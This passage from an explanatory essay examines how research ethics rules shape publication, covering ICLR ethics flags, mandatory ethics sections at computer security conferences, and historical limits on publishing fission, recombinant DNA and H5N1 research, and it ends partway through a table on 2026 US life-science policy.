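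Nishi and colleagues used ICLR because it publishes all submissions and reviews, including those of rejected papers. Among 47,893 submissions from 2021 to 2026, they found 2,498 with ethics flags. The number of flags rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. They wanted to trace the 1,857 flagged papers that were rejected or withdrawn. Reviewers have no power over a paper once it leaves the conference, so any improvement that remains is more likely to be something the authors believe in.

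Tracing them was difficult because authors often change a paper's title, summary or list of authors before submitting it elsewhere. The team searched a large publication database, found 601 promising matches and read each pair of papers. They were confident that 446 were later versions of the same project. They then located the ethical concern in the original review and compared the relevant parts of the two versions.

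| What changed in response to the concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing visible | 217 | 48.7% |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34.3% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 12.8% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3.1% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1.1% |

In 370 cases (83%), the authors left the research itself unchanged. In the other 76, they made changes such as adding safety tests, obtaining consent, removing identifying information, or restricting access to data. "Procedures" includes the release of data and models as well as consent and oversight, so these figures do not show how many authors changed what they published.

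Nishi and colleagues read the full review history of 25 cases to see why authors had or had not made changes. Authors often replied to ethical criticism at length while reviewers could still raise their scores. Some made partial concessions, but after ICLR rejected the paper, the later version did not include them. These authors may have made the concessions only to please the reviewers, forgotten them, or decided that different reviewers would care about different things. In most of the 25 cases, only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, and authors sometimes saw the concern as a disagreement about the conventions of another discipline.

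The team asked 25 researchers for interviews, and three agreed. The first said that the new version of the paper was mostly similar, with another table and more measurements, and that peer review mainly filtered out papers. The second considered several of the criticisms fair but thought that reviewers from computer science had focused on one aspect and missed the larger picture. This researcher's team cut the disputed part, rewrote the introduction and recruited 5,000 people for another round of data labelling. The third rewrote the introduction and summary, left the methods and results almost unchanged, and compared review to a coin flip.

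More than 2,000 papers were flagged, so three people cannot represent everyone who wrote one, and those willing to talk may differ from those who were not. But the three authors' answers help explain the numbers. None of them described an ethics flag as a reason to take their research in a new direction. The comparison with a coin flip is also not far from what NeurIPS found when two committees assessed the same papers. Authors have little reason to redesign a project over a concern that the next reviewers will probably not share.

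Counting all 370 papers as failures would overstate the problem. Ethics reviewers at NeurIPS often asked only for a better discussion of the risks. If ICLR reviewers made similar requests, some of the 153 changes in wording were an adequate response. Some flags were probably mistaken too, and authors were right to ignore those. Nishi and colleagues did not publish a breakdown that separates these cases from those in which authors ignored a serious problem.

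### How large the effect could be

The 17% figure covers only the papers that the team managed to trace, so the true share of projects that changed depends on what happened to the other 1,411. Their authors may have abandoned them, published them in an unrecognisable form, or still be working on them. Nishi and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed authors who gave up a project because of a flag, which would be the strongest possible effect.

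| Assumption about the 1,411 untraced papers | Calculation | Share that changed |
|---|---|---|
| They changed as often as the traced papers | 76 ÷ 446 | 17% |
| None of them changed | 76 ÷ 1,857 | 4% |
| Authors changed or dropped all of them because of the flag | (76 + 1,411) ÷ 1,857 | 80% |

The 80% figure is far too high, because researchers abandon rejected papers for many reasons, such as weak results or a student leaving. The 4% figure is probably too low, since at least a few of the missing authors must have changed something. This range is too wide to show how often flagged projects change, but the study does show that many continue after a flag without any visible change to the research.

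Even the lowest figure is correct only if the flag caused all 76 changes. Authors revise rejected papers anyway, and many would have added a safety test or cleaned up their data without an ethics flag. Measuring the flag's effect would require tracing unflagged rejected papers on similar subjects. If 17% of those also gained new safeguards, the flags would have achieved nothing among the traced papers, but if only 5% did, the flags might explain most of the difference. The same comparison would show whether authors abandon flagged projects more often than others. Reviewers flag so inconsistently that it should be possible to find pairs of similar papers where only one was flagged.

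The study also leaves out the 641 flagged ICLR papers that were neither rejected nor withdrawn. Reviewers have the most influence over papers close to acceptance, because the authors have something to gain by cooperating. All eight papers that NeurIPS accepted conditionally in 2021 eventually met their conditions. The effect on accepted papers could therefore be larger than on those Nishi and colleagues followed.

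Their main recommendation is that authors confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit a paper, and say whether they changed the research or dispute the concern. An independent ethics reviewer would then reassess the issue. This would make it harder for authors to quietly drop a concession. But it could also make a mistaken flag follow a paper from one conference to the next, and authors might avoid conferences that ask for these disclosures.

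They also recommend reviewing projects before the experiments are finished, as Stanford's ethics board does. Most researchers surveyed at Stanford felt that the review had influenced their project. Nishi and colleagues, however, compared documents instead of asking authors, so the two results together do not show how much early review helps.

### Recognising misuse and doing something about it

Authors can also discuss a danger thoroughly without taking steps to reduce it. The clearest evidence comes from research on AI agents that attack computer systems, which could obviously be misused. *Recognition Without Mitigation* covers 54 such papers from 2023 to 2026. Far more of them acknowledge the risk of misuse than report a concrete countermeasure, which fits the pattern at ICLR.

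These researchers described in 91% of the papers how they had prevented accidents during their own experiments, for example by isolating the test systems. They did much less to protect people from others misusing the finished tool. Only 31% of the papers included any advice for defenders, and most of it was general.

Recognising the risk of misuse may lead researchers to do a little more about it. According to *Recognition Without Mitigation*, 52% of the papers that acknowledged misuse offered general advice or stronger protection, compared with 9% of those that did not. Concrete countermeasures appeared in 23% and 4% respectively, but with so few papers this difference could be due to chance. Even a large difference would not show that writing about misuse makes researchers act on it, because those who worry about misuse are likely to do both.

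The survey could only count what authors reported, so it may have missed teams that withheld code for safety without saying so. Most of the papers came out before the leading security conferences introduced their 2026 ethics rules, including the mandatory ethics section at USENIX Security, so the survey shows how researchers behaved before those rules and can't show whether the rules work.

### Rules written by other researchers

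Conference organisers, who are mostly researchers themselves, set all the requirements these studies examined, and most authors who had to follow them had no part in drafting them. None of the studies compares a rule that researchers helped to write with one that others imposed on them, and none includes a rule from outside science.

The change at NeurIPS between 2020 and 2021 comes closest to a test of whether consulting authors helps, because the second set of chairs drew on authors' opinions before replacing the broader impact statement. But they also changed the format, guidance, page limit and ethics review at the same time, and authors had had a year to get used to the requirement. Even if discussions of harm improved in 2021, the improvement could not be attributed to the consultation.

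The conferences show that researchers do not necessarily give careful answers just because a rule comes from inside their field. Language technology researchers developed the ACL checklist for their own colleagues, many of whom still left the explanations blank. A government checklist might have produced even worse answers, or better ones if officials had read them.

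## The mandatory ethics section at security conferences

The ethics rules at computer security conferences are a test of whether researchers resent rules because outsiders wrote them. Members of the field wrote these rules after years of discussion, and some authors still resented them. Computer security also faces much the same publication problem as AI, since a paper describing a new attack can help criminals as well as defenders.

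*Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of these rules. It covers the four leading security and privacy conferences: USENIX Security, IEEE S&P, ACM CCS and NDSS.

### From botnets to ethics committees

In the 2000s, researchers had early arguments about whether they could infiltrate botnets, which are networks of infected computers that criminals control remotely, to study them. They also argued about using leaked personal data. The conferences were still small enough for the programme committee, the researchers who select the papers, to meet in one room and discuss every submission, so reviewers could raise ethical concerns without a written rule.

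In 2009 David Dittrich, Michael Bailey and Sven Dietrich proposed ethical standards for security research. Around 2010 the USENIX Association, which runs computing conferences, held workshops on research ethics. The Menlo Report, which Dittrich and Bailey wrote with two other people, came out in 2012 and set out four principles for computing research: respect for persons, beneficence (which includes weighing harms against benefits), justice, and respect for law and the public interest.

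Hantke and colleagues read 99 calls for papers from four security conferences. USENIX Security added one sentence about ethics to its call in 2013, NDSS followed in 2015, and the other two did so in 2017. But none of the calls cited the Menlo Report until IEEE S&P's did in 2022, ten years after the report came out.

They infer that the discussions behind the report stayed within a small circle of researchers with a particular interest in ethics. Their interviewees also found the report hard to act on and too focused on the problems of its time. The two explanations may be connected, since people who already care about a problem can agree on principles without finding out what a busy colleague would need to apply them.

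The Menlo Report may have had influence despite the missing citations, since the organisers who wrote the sentence in 2013 may well have read it. Hantke and colleagues also searched papers published since 2000 for terms such as "ethical considerations" and "review board". These terms were rare until the late 2000s and appeared in 22.3% of papers by 2024, but the team saw no clear trend after the report came out. They suggest that some of the growth may come from an increase in research on human users, where authors have long discussed ethics.

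By this standard, five years without a known adopter is too short a time to write off the Partnership on AI's white paper. But it took more than time to bring ethics rules into the security conferences. IEEE S&P accepted a paper known as "Hypocrite Commits" for its 2021 conference. For the study, researchers at the University of Minnesota had deliberately submitted flawed code to the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used free operating system, without its developers' consent. The developers objected, and the researchers withdrew the paper, as *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (Ramulu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) recounts.

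Nine of the 20 people Hantke and colleagues interviewed mentioned this paper when explaining why the conferences had made ethics part of reviewing. One senior researcher thought it was only "a catalyst" and that society in general had become more concerned about ethics. The conferences had also grown too large for informal discussion, as submissions had more than doubled since 2020.

IEEE S&P and USENIX Security set up research ethics committees in 2022, and NDSS now has one too. The first committee at USENIX Security had 15 experienced reviewers. When a reviewer flags a paper, one or two committee members examine it, question the authors and make a recommendation. The committee cannot reject the paper, because the programme chairs make the final decision. CCS leaves this work to the chairs of its subject tracks.

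### The 2025 rule and the rejected papers

USENIX Security went further for its 2025 conference. Its *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2024), dated 24 June, required every paper to discuss ethics, even if its authors thought the subject did not apply. The first deadline was 4 September, about ten weeks later, and the organisers acknowledged that some projects had already started. Authors got an extra page for the discussion and had to confirm that they had read the guidelines and believed their research and their plans for it were ethical.

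The rule required authors to consider harm that could result from publishing their work as well as from their experiments. USENIX warned in its guidelines that the most ethical choice is sometimes not to publish. The same call introduced an open science policy that required authors to share their data and code or explain why they could not. An author with a dangerous tool therefore had to reconcile the two policies and discuss both on the same extra page.

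The requirement then changed twice in about a year.

| Deadline | What authors had to provide |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | A clearly marked section on ethics, in the main text, on the extra page or in both |
| January 2025 | A section titled "Ethics considerations", immediately before the references |
| August 2025, for the 2026 conference | A separate appendix titled "Ethical Considerations", analysing how the work affects everyone with a stake in it, or justifying another approach |

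USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2024), published 13 days before the first deadline, did not yet specify a fixed heading, so the organisers tightened the rule only after authors had submitted under the looser version. The required heading later changed, and anyone who reused the 2025 heading in 2026 would have the wrong title. USENIX's 2026 call lists incorrect naming of the appendix among the faults for which the chairs may reject a paper without review.

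Hantke and colleagues report that the 2025 rule surprised many authors and led to a rejection rate of over 20% in the first cycle, mainly because papers had no ethics section. The conference's own figures cover a slightly different category, administrative rejections for breaking the submission policies. *An Analysis of the Peer Review Process in Security* (Doupé, 2025) quotes the programme chairs as writing that they rejected 350 of 2,385 submissions (14.7%) on these grounds, 245 in the first cycle and 105 in the second.

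An administrative rejection means that a paper broke the conference's rules, which is no evidence that the research was unethical. The total also includes other violations, such as exceeding the page limit or revealing the authors' names, so missing ethics sections account for at most 245 of the first-cycle rejections, and probably somewhat fewer.

The chairs' numbers also allow a rough comparison of the two cycles. If 245 papers were more than 20% of the first cycle, that cycle had fewer than 1,225 submissions, which leaves more than 1,160 for the second. The second cycle's rate was therefore at most about 9%, less than half the first cycle's, even though the rule had become stricter about the heading and its position. Authors had probably heard about the earlier rejections, and an exact heading is harder to overlook than a general instruction. The fall suggests that authors learned to include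 the section, but it does not establish whether they thought harder about ethics.

### What researchers thought of it

Hantke interviewed ten senior and ten junior researchers between April 2025 and January 2026. Eight of the senior researchers had chaired a programme committee, and most of the junior ones were doctoral students. The interviews lasted between 42 and 110 minutes. His team also studied 37 review forms dating back to 2019 to see how conferences asked reviewers about ethics.

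The interviews are better evidence of why people liked or disliked the rule than of how many did. Twenty people are too few to show how common an opinion is among thousands of researchers. Those who agreed to talk may care more about ethics than most, and they may have wanted to sound responsible. The team chose the senior researchers for their roles and found the junior ones through a random selection of papers that the four conferences published in 2025. This method was unlikely to include authors who gave up after a rejection, though they had the most reason to be angry.

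More than half of the interviewees said ethics sections helped them reflect on their research. One recalled thinking more about ethics for USENIX Security 2025 than for any other conference, and now uses that reflection as a starting point for later papers. Others said the sections gave junior researchers examples to follow and helped reviewers understand decisions that authors used to leave unexplained. Supporters also had a good reason to make the section compulsory. One interviewee said the papers with the worst problems came from authors who did not realise that ethics applied to them, and who would never write a voluntary section.

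A programme chair said of the requirement that "almost anyone I've talked to hates it", mainly because of the rejections. Two junior researchers admitted to copying text from other papers or using language models to write the section. Another interviewee, a senior researcher, warned that strict enforcement could encourage this, comparing it to complicated password rules, which lead people to reuse passwords and so make them less secure.

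Six interviewees thought that some research, such as work on cryptography or the analysis of code on the researcher's own computer, did not need a detailed ethics discussion. USENIX replied that its conference is about applications, so it expects ethics to play a role in every paper. Two people doubted that the benefits outweighed the burden, because few submissions had ever raised serious concerns. Others had less sympathy for the rejected authors and said those authors were responsible for reading the call for papers.

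The same person may learn from writing the section and still be furious that a colleague's paper was rejected over a heading. One chair said the requirement "helps and doesn't help at the same time". Copied text may or may not be a temporary problem. A senior interviewee expected vague sections to become less common as authors gained experience, and reviewers could help by commenting on them. If the copying continues for years, authors will be complying in name only, as they did at the journal that required the ARRIVE checklist.

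### Why people resented a rule from their own field

Half of the interviewees complained that conferences changed their guidelines from year to year. Junior researchers in particular could have a paper rejected over a small mismatch with the guidelines, or have to rewrite the same section each time they submitted to a different conference. A senior researcher blamed programme chairs, who each want to try a few experiments and seldom evaluate them. The conferences also sometimes disagree on substance. One interviewee knew of a paper that one of the four conferences had rejected on ethical grounds and another had accepted.

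Authors also lacked guidance, especially in areas where few people had written about ethics. One theorist could not fit a project into any of the suggested categories and turned to earlier papers and language models for advice. This person was looking for an answer, so using a language model is not always a sign of indifference. Ramulu and colleagues examined 1,154 security papers from 2024, interviewed 24 researchers, and found that authors reported on ethics inconsistently.

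Some researchers have tried to supply the missing guidance themselves. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) responds to the 2026 requirement. Huiyun Peng, a co-author, advised researchers to treat ethics standards as support, according to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity research is getting new ethics rules*. That is easier when guidance arrives before the research is finished, but the guide appeared in August 2025, the month of the first deadline.

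Better instructions might not be enough, because many researchers have had little ethics training. Only seven of the 20 interviewees reported any, even though the sample probably leaned towards people who care about ethics. Conferences tend to leave this training to universities. Three junior researchers wanted to consult an ethics committee before starting a project, but at least four senior ones thought the committees had no time for such consultations. Two senior interviewees recalled an earlier advice service that had closed, partly because few people used it, and suspected that the authors who most needed advice didn't realise they needed it.

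Rejecting papers on formalities made all of this worse. An author who had thought carefully about a project's ethics could lose months for putting the discussion under the wrong heading, while someone who pasted a paragraph under the right one would pass the first check. Authors could reasonably conclude that the conference cared more about how the section was labeled than about the ethics of the work.

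These causes can all operate without an outsider. Most of the complaints are about procedural justice, and the rejections may also have provoked some reactance, but security researchers themselves wrote and enforced the rule.

The idea that outsiders cause defensiveness still has some merit, because groups within a research field can see each other as outsiders. Ethics sections were already standard in usable security, which studies how people deal with security in practice. The 2025 rule extended that custom to cryptographers and others who rarely work with human subjects, and some of them may have felt that another specialty was imposing its habits on them. Junior researchers, who knew little about how the ethics committees worked, may also have seen the senior chairs as remote. This would explain why a rule from colleagues can feel foreign, though the interviews were not designed to test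 it.

It would not explain why the interviewees accepted some much more demanding rules. They widely agreed that conferences must be able to reject unethical research, even when the results are important, though they wanted authors to have a chance to respond first. They also considered it crucial to report a software flaw to the people responsible for fixing it. USENIX Security may reject a paper if its authors have not done so before submitting and cannot justify the delay. Holding back a finding while a company repairs its product is a much greater burden than writing a page about ethics, but researchers have done it for years and can see whom it protects. Some interviewees asked for exceptions, for example when a company had previously broken an agreement about timing, but they did not object to the principle.

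This suggests that people drafting AI publication guidelines could ask authors for real sacrifices if the authors understood the danger and knew in advance what to do. It is weaker evidence about asking them to withhold a model indefinitely, because security researchers who wait for a fix usually get to publish eventually.

### Outside experts and a shared body

The interviewees were also surprisingly open to outsiders. Hantke and colleagues asked them to rate several proposals on a five-point scale, with higher scores meaning more support.

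| Proposal | Average score | Main worries |
|---|---|---|
| Add outside ethics experts to the committees | 4.60 | They may not know the field, and working with them takes more coordination |
| Provide teaching material for particular research methods | 4.60 | Authors may only skim it |
| Pair new committee members with experienced ones | 4.25 | Mentoring takes time and could pass on bias |
| Train reviewers in ethics | 4.10 | Reviewers are already overworked |
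| Have one ethics committee for all four conferences | 4.00 | It is unclear who would pay for it and be accountable |
| Give authors a summary of the ethics discussion | 3.90 | It adds work and could reveal sensitive details |
| Award badges for thorough ethical discussion | 2.45 | Nobody could define a fair standard |

The experts they had in mind included philosophers, sociologists and lawyers. USENIX Security had already added philosophers to its committee in 2025 and paired each with a technical member to review papers. Two interviewees mentioned this arrangement, which reportedly worked well because each partner could explain what the other did not know.

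These scores are probably higher than they would be in practice, because the team told people to ignore whether a proposal was feasible. The question was also about experts joining a committee run by security researchers. An adviser from philosophy can reduce the workload without taking control, so someone could welcome one and still object to a government writing the rules. Even so, the high score is hard to reconcile with a general dislike of outsiders.

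A shared committee would address the complaint about inconsistency more directly. Supporters pointed out that the same people submit to and review for all four conferences. But the conferences have separate management and tight schedules, and finding enough people to work across all of them would be difficult. Some interviewees suggested a compromise: a joint body would write the general principles, and each conference would decide its own cases. Hantke and colleagues recommend a similar body, a steering group that would also produce teaching material and advise on difficult projects before they begin.

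The conferences have started to involve authors more. CCS invited public comments on a draft of its 2026 call for papers, and the chairs of USENIX Security 2026 published a report between submission cycles on how they make decisions. Hantke and colleagues have set up a public wiki that collects existing ethics policies and lets anyone in the field discuss new ones. Like the Menlo Report, the wiki could attract mainly people who already care about ethics. The authors who copied their ethics sections would be more useful contributors, because they know which parts of the instructions they could not use.

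## How physicists and biologists set limits on publication

Computer security researchers usually withhold a finding only until a company has fixed its product. In 1939, physicists had to decide whether to withhold findings on nuclear fission without knowing when it would be safe to publish them. Biologists faced similar decisions in the 1970s and in 2011. Governments, a city council and the public became involved in these cases, so they provide evidence about pressure from outside science, which the conferences cannot provide.

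### Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1942

In 1935 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, suspected that a nuclear chain reaction could release enormous energy. Although there was not yet much to keep secret, he suggested that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he was then considering. They also disliked secrecy and suspected that he had patented his ideas to make money. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs these events from archives and interviews.

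In January 1939 physicists learned that a neutron, one of the particles in an atom's nucleus, could split a uranium atom. If each split released enough new neutrons to split more atoms, a bomb might be possible. Szilard, by then in New York, asked Enrico Fermi of Columbia University to keep work on fission secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" because he thought fission was unlikely to release enough neutrons. Szilard later recalled that they both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down an unlikely danger, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the danger was real.

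On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival team in Paris. Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that he proposed that nobody publish on the subject if fission turned out to release neutrons. He also promised to cable if the Americans agreed on anything. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later and did not mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks, so the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they reported in print that fission does release neutrons.

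The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the journal *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi believed that publication was basic to scientific morality, but he accepted the majority's wish and asked the journal to wait.

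Szilard and Victor Weisskopf drafted the plan in a telegram to Paris on 31 March. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to prove who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them until it was safe. In the meantime, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Researchers could therefore delay publication without losing credit or falling behind their colleagues.

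Two prominent British physicists promised their support, and a laboratory in Washington agreed to withhold future papers. Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts, but went along with the attempt. Joliot refused. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account, attributes his refusal to one letter in *Physical Review* that appeared before all the Americans had joined. Weart instead points to a news release that wrongly suggested the Washington laboratory had already published the French result. Joliot's team cabled that the proposal was "very reasonable" but had come too late.

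The French also objected because they believed in open science, doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement, and needed credit for their discoveries to raise money for nuclear power. They expected private copies to reach Germany anyway. As far as they knew, the plan came from two refugees with little standing at Columbia, and they might have taken it more seriously from Fermi or Bohr. But most of Joliot's objections were about whether the plan would work.

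The Columbia group gave up and published. On 22 April Joliot's team published an estimate that each fission released three or four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

After war broke out in September 1939, British, French and German scientists stopped publishing on fission, but most Americans continued. Szilard held back his own paper on how to build a reactor and persuaded a few others to withhold theirs. He also suggested extra pay for young physicists, who would be giving up publications before they had established their reputations. The government committee responsible for uranium research left decisions about secrecy to the scientists. At one of its meetings in April 1940, an admiral suggested that they impose whatever censorship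 they felt they needed.

In the summer of 1940, Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. He worked through the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences. His committee cleared the harmless papers and circulated the others to a limited number of researchers. He told the editors that he expected to publish those papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgment of the authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks his committee controlled all American publication on fission, although no law required anyone to cooperate. The plan was similar to Szilard's earlier one, but Germany was now defeating France, and Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months before.

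At least one withheld result may have mattered a lot. Fermi and a student had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, but he kept it secret after George Pegram, a senior colleague at Columbia, asked him to. Later that year German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never got enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing the figure could conceivably have changed the course of the war. This is better evidence for withholding research than OpenAI could offer after GPT-2, though the benefit of secrecy depended on the Germans' mistake.

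Withholding papers also revealed information. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, Aidinoff and Kaiser's essay on what history can teach people who govern AI, describes how the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov and his colleagues noticed that *Physical Review* was printing fewer papers on fission. They took this as confirmation that nuclear weapons were possible and tried harder to convince Moscow.

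The physicists ran their own censorship for about two years. In June 1942 the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, brought the research under military control. Officials investigated researchers' backgrounds and limited what each could know. After the war, the Atomic Energy Act made whole categories of nuclear research secret from the moment it was produced. Aidinoff and Kaiser argue that officials used this system to silence critics and cut off legitimate research, while the Soviet Union built its own bombs within a few years. Three leading physicists were still debating in the 1940s when to publish the papers that *Physical Review* had held back, according to letters described in APS News (2024).

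### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1977

In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that harmless microbes might acquire genes that cause cancer, or that dangerous bacteria might become resistant to antibiotics. In 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and colleagues from other leading institutions published an open letter asking researchers to stop certain experiments until someone had assessed the risks. They asked for more than Szilard, who had only wanted physicists to keep their results private.

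The same group began drafting the rules. The National Academy of Sciences asked them for recommendations to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. In February 1975 they met a larger group at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. Almost everyone there was a life scientist. They recommended extending the moratorium and proposed a way to assess each experiment's risk and the facilities needed to contain it. In June 1976 the NIH based its guidelines for the researchers it funded on these recommendations.

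Many biologists had supported the moratorium. They had been consulted, but they had other reasons to accept it, since it was temporary, came from respected colleagues, and covered only some experiments. They could also tell more easily than physicists in 1939 whether competitors were holding back too, because a team that broke the moratorium would reveal the breach when it published.

Aidinoff and Kaiser object that the usual admiring account of Asilomar, in which scientists successfully governed themselves, leaves out most of the story. On the evening the NIH announced its guidelines, Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on the research at Harvard and MIT. He said the public should have a major role in the debate because everyone in the city would be affected. The city set up a review board and threatened to ban the research completely if the board could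 not agree on acceptable rules.

The Cambridge board held public meetings twice a week through the autumn of 1976. Harvard and MIT scientists explained their plans to people without scientific training, and the board hosted debates over competing safety proposals. Residents wanted to go beyond the federal guidelines, with a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections. The city council passed an ordinance in February 1977, two years after Asilomar. Ann Arbor, San Diego, Princeton and several other cities also debated their own rules, and none simply adopted the federal ones.

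Aidinoff and Kaiser are right that Asilomar did not settle the matter. The scientists who met there could not speak for people living next to the laboratories, whom the Cambridge scientists had to win over. But the Asilomar rules supplied much of the technical content, and residents added to them. Without Asilomar, the Cambridge board would have had to work out from the beginning what precautions different experiments needed.

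How much the negotiation helped research is less clear. Aidinoff and Kaiser credit it with building the trust that let Cambridge become a centre of biotechnology. That is plausible, but a city with both Harvard and MIT might have become one anyway. The threatened ban also makes it hard to separate the effect of discussion from that of pressure, since scientists may have explained themselves patiently out of respect for the public, to keep their laboratories open, or both.

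The NIH guidelines lasted, with revisions, for almost 50 years. In August 2026 the agency proposed to replace them with rules covering all biohazards. According to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), it held six regional listening sessions and some smaller meetings before drafting the new rules, then invited comments until October. Biologists had largely drafted the rules in 1975, but this time the agency wrote the draft and consulted biologists, safety staff and the public.

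### Bird flu, 2011 to 2012

In 2011, Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin submitted papers on making H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. H5N1 rarely infected people but had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. The experiments had already been done, so the question was how much to publish.

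In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the general findings but leave out details that would let someone repeat the work. The board had no power to enforce this advice. Its members included scientists, so the advice did not come entirely from outside science, but neither team had helped to write it.

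In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of experiment. They said the work was important and safe, but acknowledged that governments and the public needed time to discuss it. The pause applied to future experiments and did not settle whether to publish the two papers.

Fouchier's quarrel with his own government looks more like reactance. The Dutch authorities told him he needed an export licence to send his paper to *Science*. He first said he would publish without one, then applied under protest and got it. But he also had an argument, easy to miss if one judges only his tone, that export rules exempt basic research.

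The recommendation to leave out details did not last. In February a meeting at the World Health Organization, attended mostly by flu experts, favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. At the end of March the American board examined revised versions and voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The new versions explained the risks and benefits more clearly, and nobody had found a practical way to give the missing details only to the people who needed them. Both papers came out within three months. The pause in experiments lasted until January 2013, much longer than its organizers had planned.

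Virologists never agreed about the experiments themselves. Fouchier and Kawaoka defended them, arguing that health officials could look for the dangerous mutations in wild viruses. Simon Wain-Hobson was still objecting 14 years later. His *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* describes the two teams as having turned bird flu into "a novel human pathogen". Both sides were virologists, so neither ignorance of the science nor hostility to outsiders explains the split. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) notes that the risks are hard to calculate and that the argument became more bitter after the Covid-19 pandemic began.

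"Gain of function" is a loose name for experiments that give an organism new or stronger abilities, and many of them carry little risk. On 17 October 2014, the American government surprised researchers by pausing new funding for such work on certain viruses. It also asked scientists already doing this research on flu, SARS and MERS to stop until a risk assessment was finished. Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research* reports that many were unsure how to proceed, while Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, called the decision "really excellent news".

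### Whether life scientists changed their work

Famous disputes reveal little about what most biologists do. In 2007 the National Research Council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) surveyed life scientists about dual-use research. The Council published the results in *A Survey of Attitudes and Actions on Dual Use Research* (2009). Researchers helped shape the questions through consultations and four focus groups.

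The organizers invited 10,000 AAAS members, and 1,570 (15.7%) completed the questionnaire. A minority said they had already changed their work because of dual-use concerns, for example by avoiding some projects or collaborations or by not communicating some results, though no rule required it. But scientists who worry about misuse were probably more likely to answer, so the true share may have been smaller. The survey also relied on self-reports and could not show whether the changes made anyone safer, since it counted a biologist who dropped a harmless project out of vague anxiety the same as one who withheld a dangerous method.

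The National Research Council concluded that there might be considerable support for oversight that scientists develop and carry out themselves. It also saw a need to explain which research was of concern and what scientists could do about it. AI researchers asked for similar guidance when NeurIPS introduced broader impact statements.

Other studies suggest that many biologists had not thought about the problem enough to change anything. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* cites many studies finding that few practising scientists were aware of the destructive potential of their work. Awareness varied by field in a Swiss project that began among scientists. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* reports that people working with dangerous agents such as flu viruses regularly discussed security in their laboratories, while participants in other fields thought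 awareness was low among their colleagues, students and even biosafety officers. Those who discussed security may have been responding to rules for dangerous agents as much as to their own concern.

Journals were not much better prepared. *One Study, Two Paths*, a 2012 article about dual-use research, describes a random survey of 400 life-science journals by David Resnik and colleagues. Of the 155 that replied, only 7.7%, or about 12, had a written policy on dual-use papers. One editor had reviewed such papers without having heard the term "dual use". Another appeared to think that a dual-use policy meant using two different methods of peer review. Resnik said that most editors did not want interference from the government or any other organization. His comment is some evidence of defensiveness, but the survey also shows that editors often did not understand what they were rejecting.

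### American rules from 2024 to 2026

In May 2024, according to NIH, the United States merged its separate dual-use policies from 2012, 2014 and 2017 into one policy covering dual-use research of concern and pathogens that could cause a pandemic. The policy directly covered only federally funded work, but Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that institutions receiving federal money were supposed to oversee privately funded projects in a similar way. In an article summarised by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, supporters called the policy "not perfect" but the clearest set of rules in the world for this research. They wanted Congress to extend it to privately funded research and the government to set rules for AI tools that could help design toxins.

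The 2024 policy did not last long. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that promised stricter rules on dangerous gain-of-function research. Some scientists welcomed it, but several experts called its wording vague and too broad, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. The NIH ended funding for this research in countries of concern or with poor oversight, and suspended the rest, according to a notice quoted by the University of Maine. In September, Reason (2025) reported that officials had missed the order's deadlines for a new policy.

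The White House science office approved the replacement policy on high-risk life science research on 20 July 2026 and released it eight days later. Earlier policies relied on a limited list of pathogens, while the new one depends on what an experiment might cause, as Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*. A rule about consequences can cover new dangers that a list can miss, but it is harder to follow because scientists may disagree about whether it applies.

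The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) names seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it resist treatment, or recreating an extinct one. The policy treats different kinds of research as follows.

| Research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
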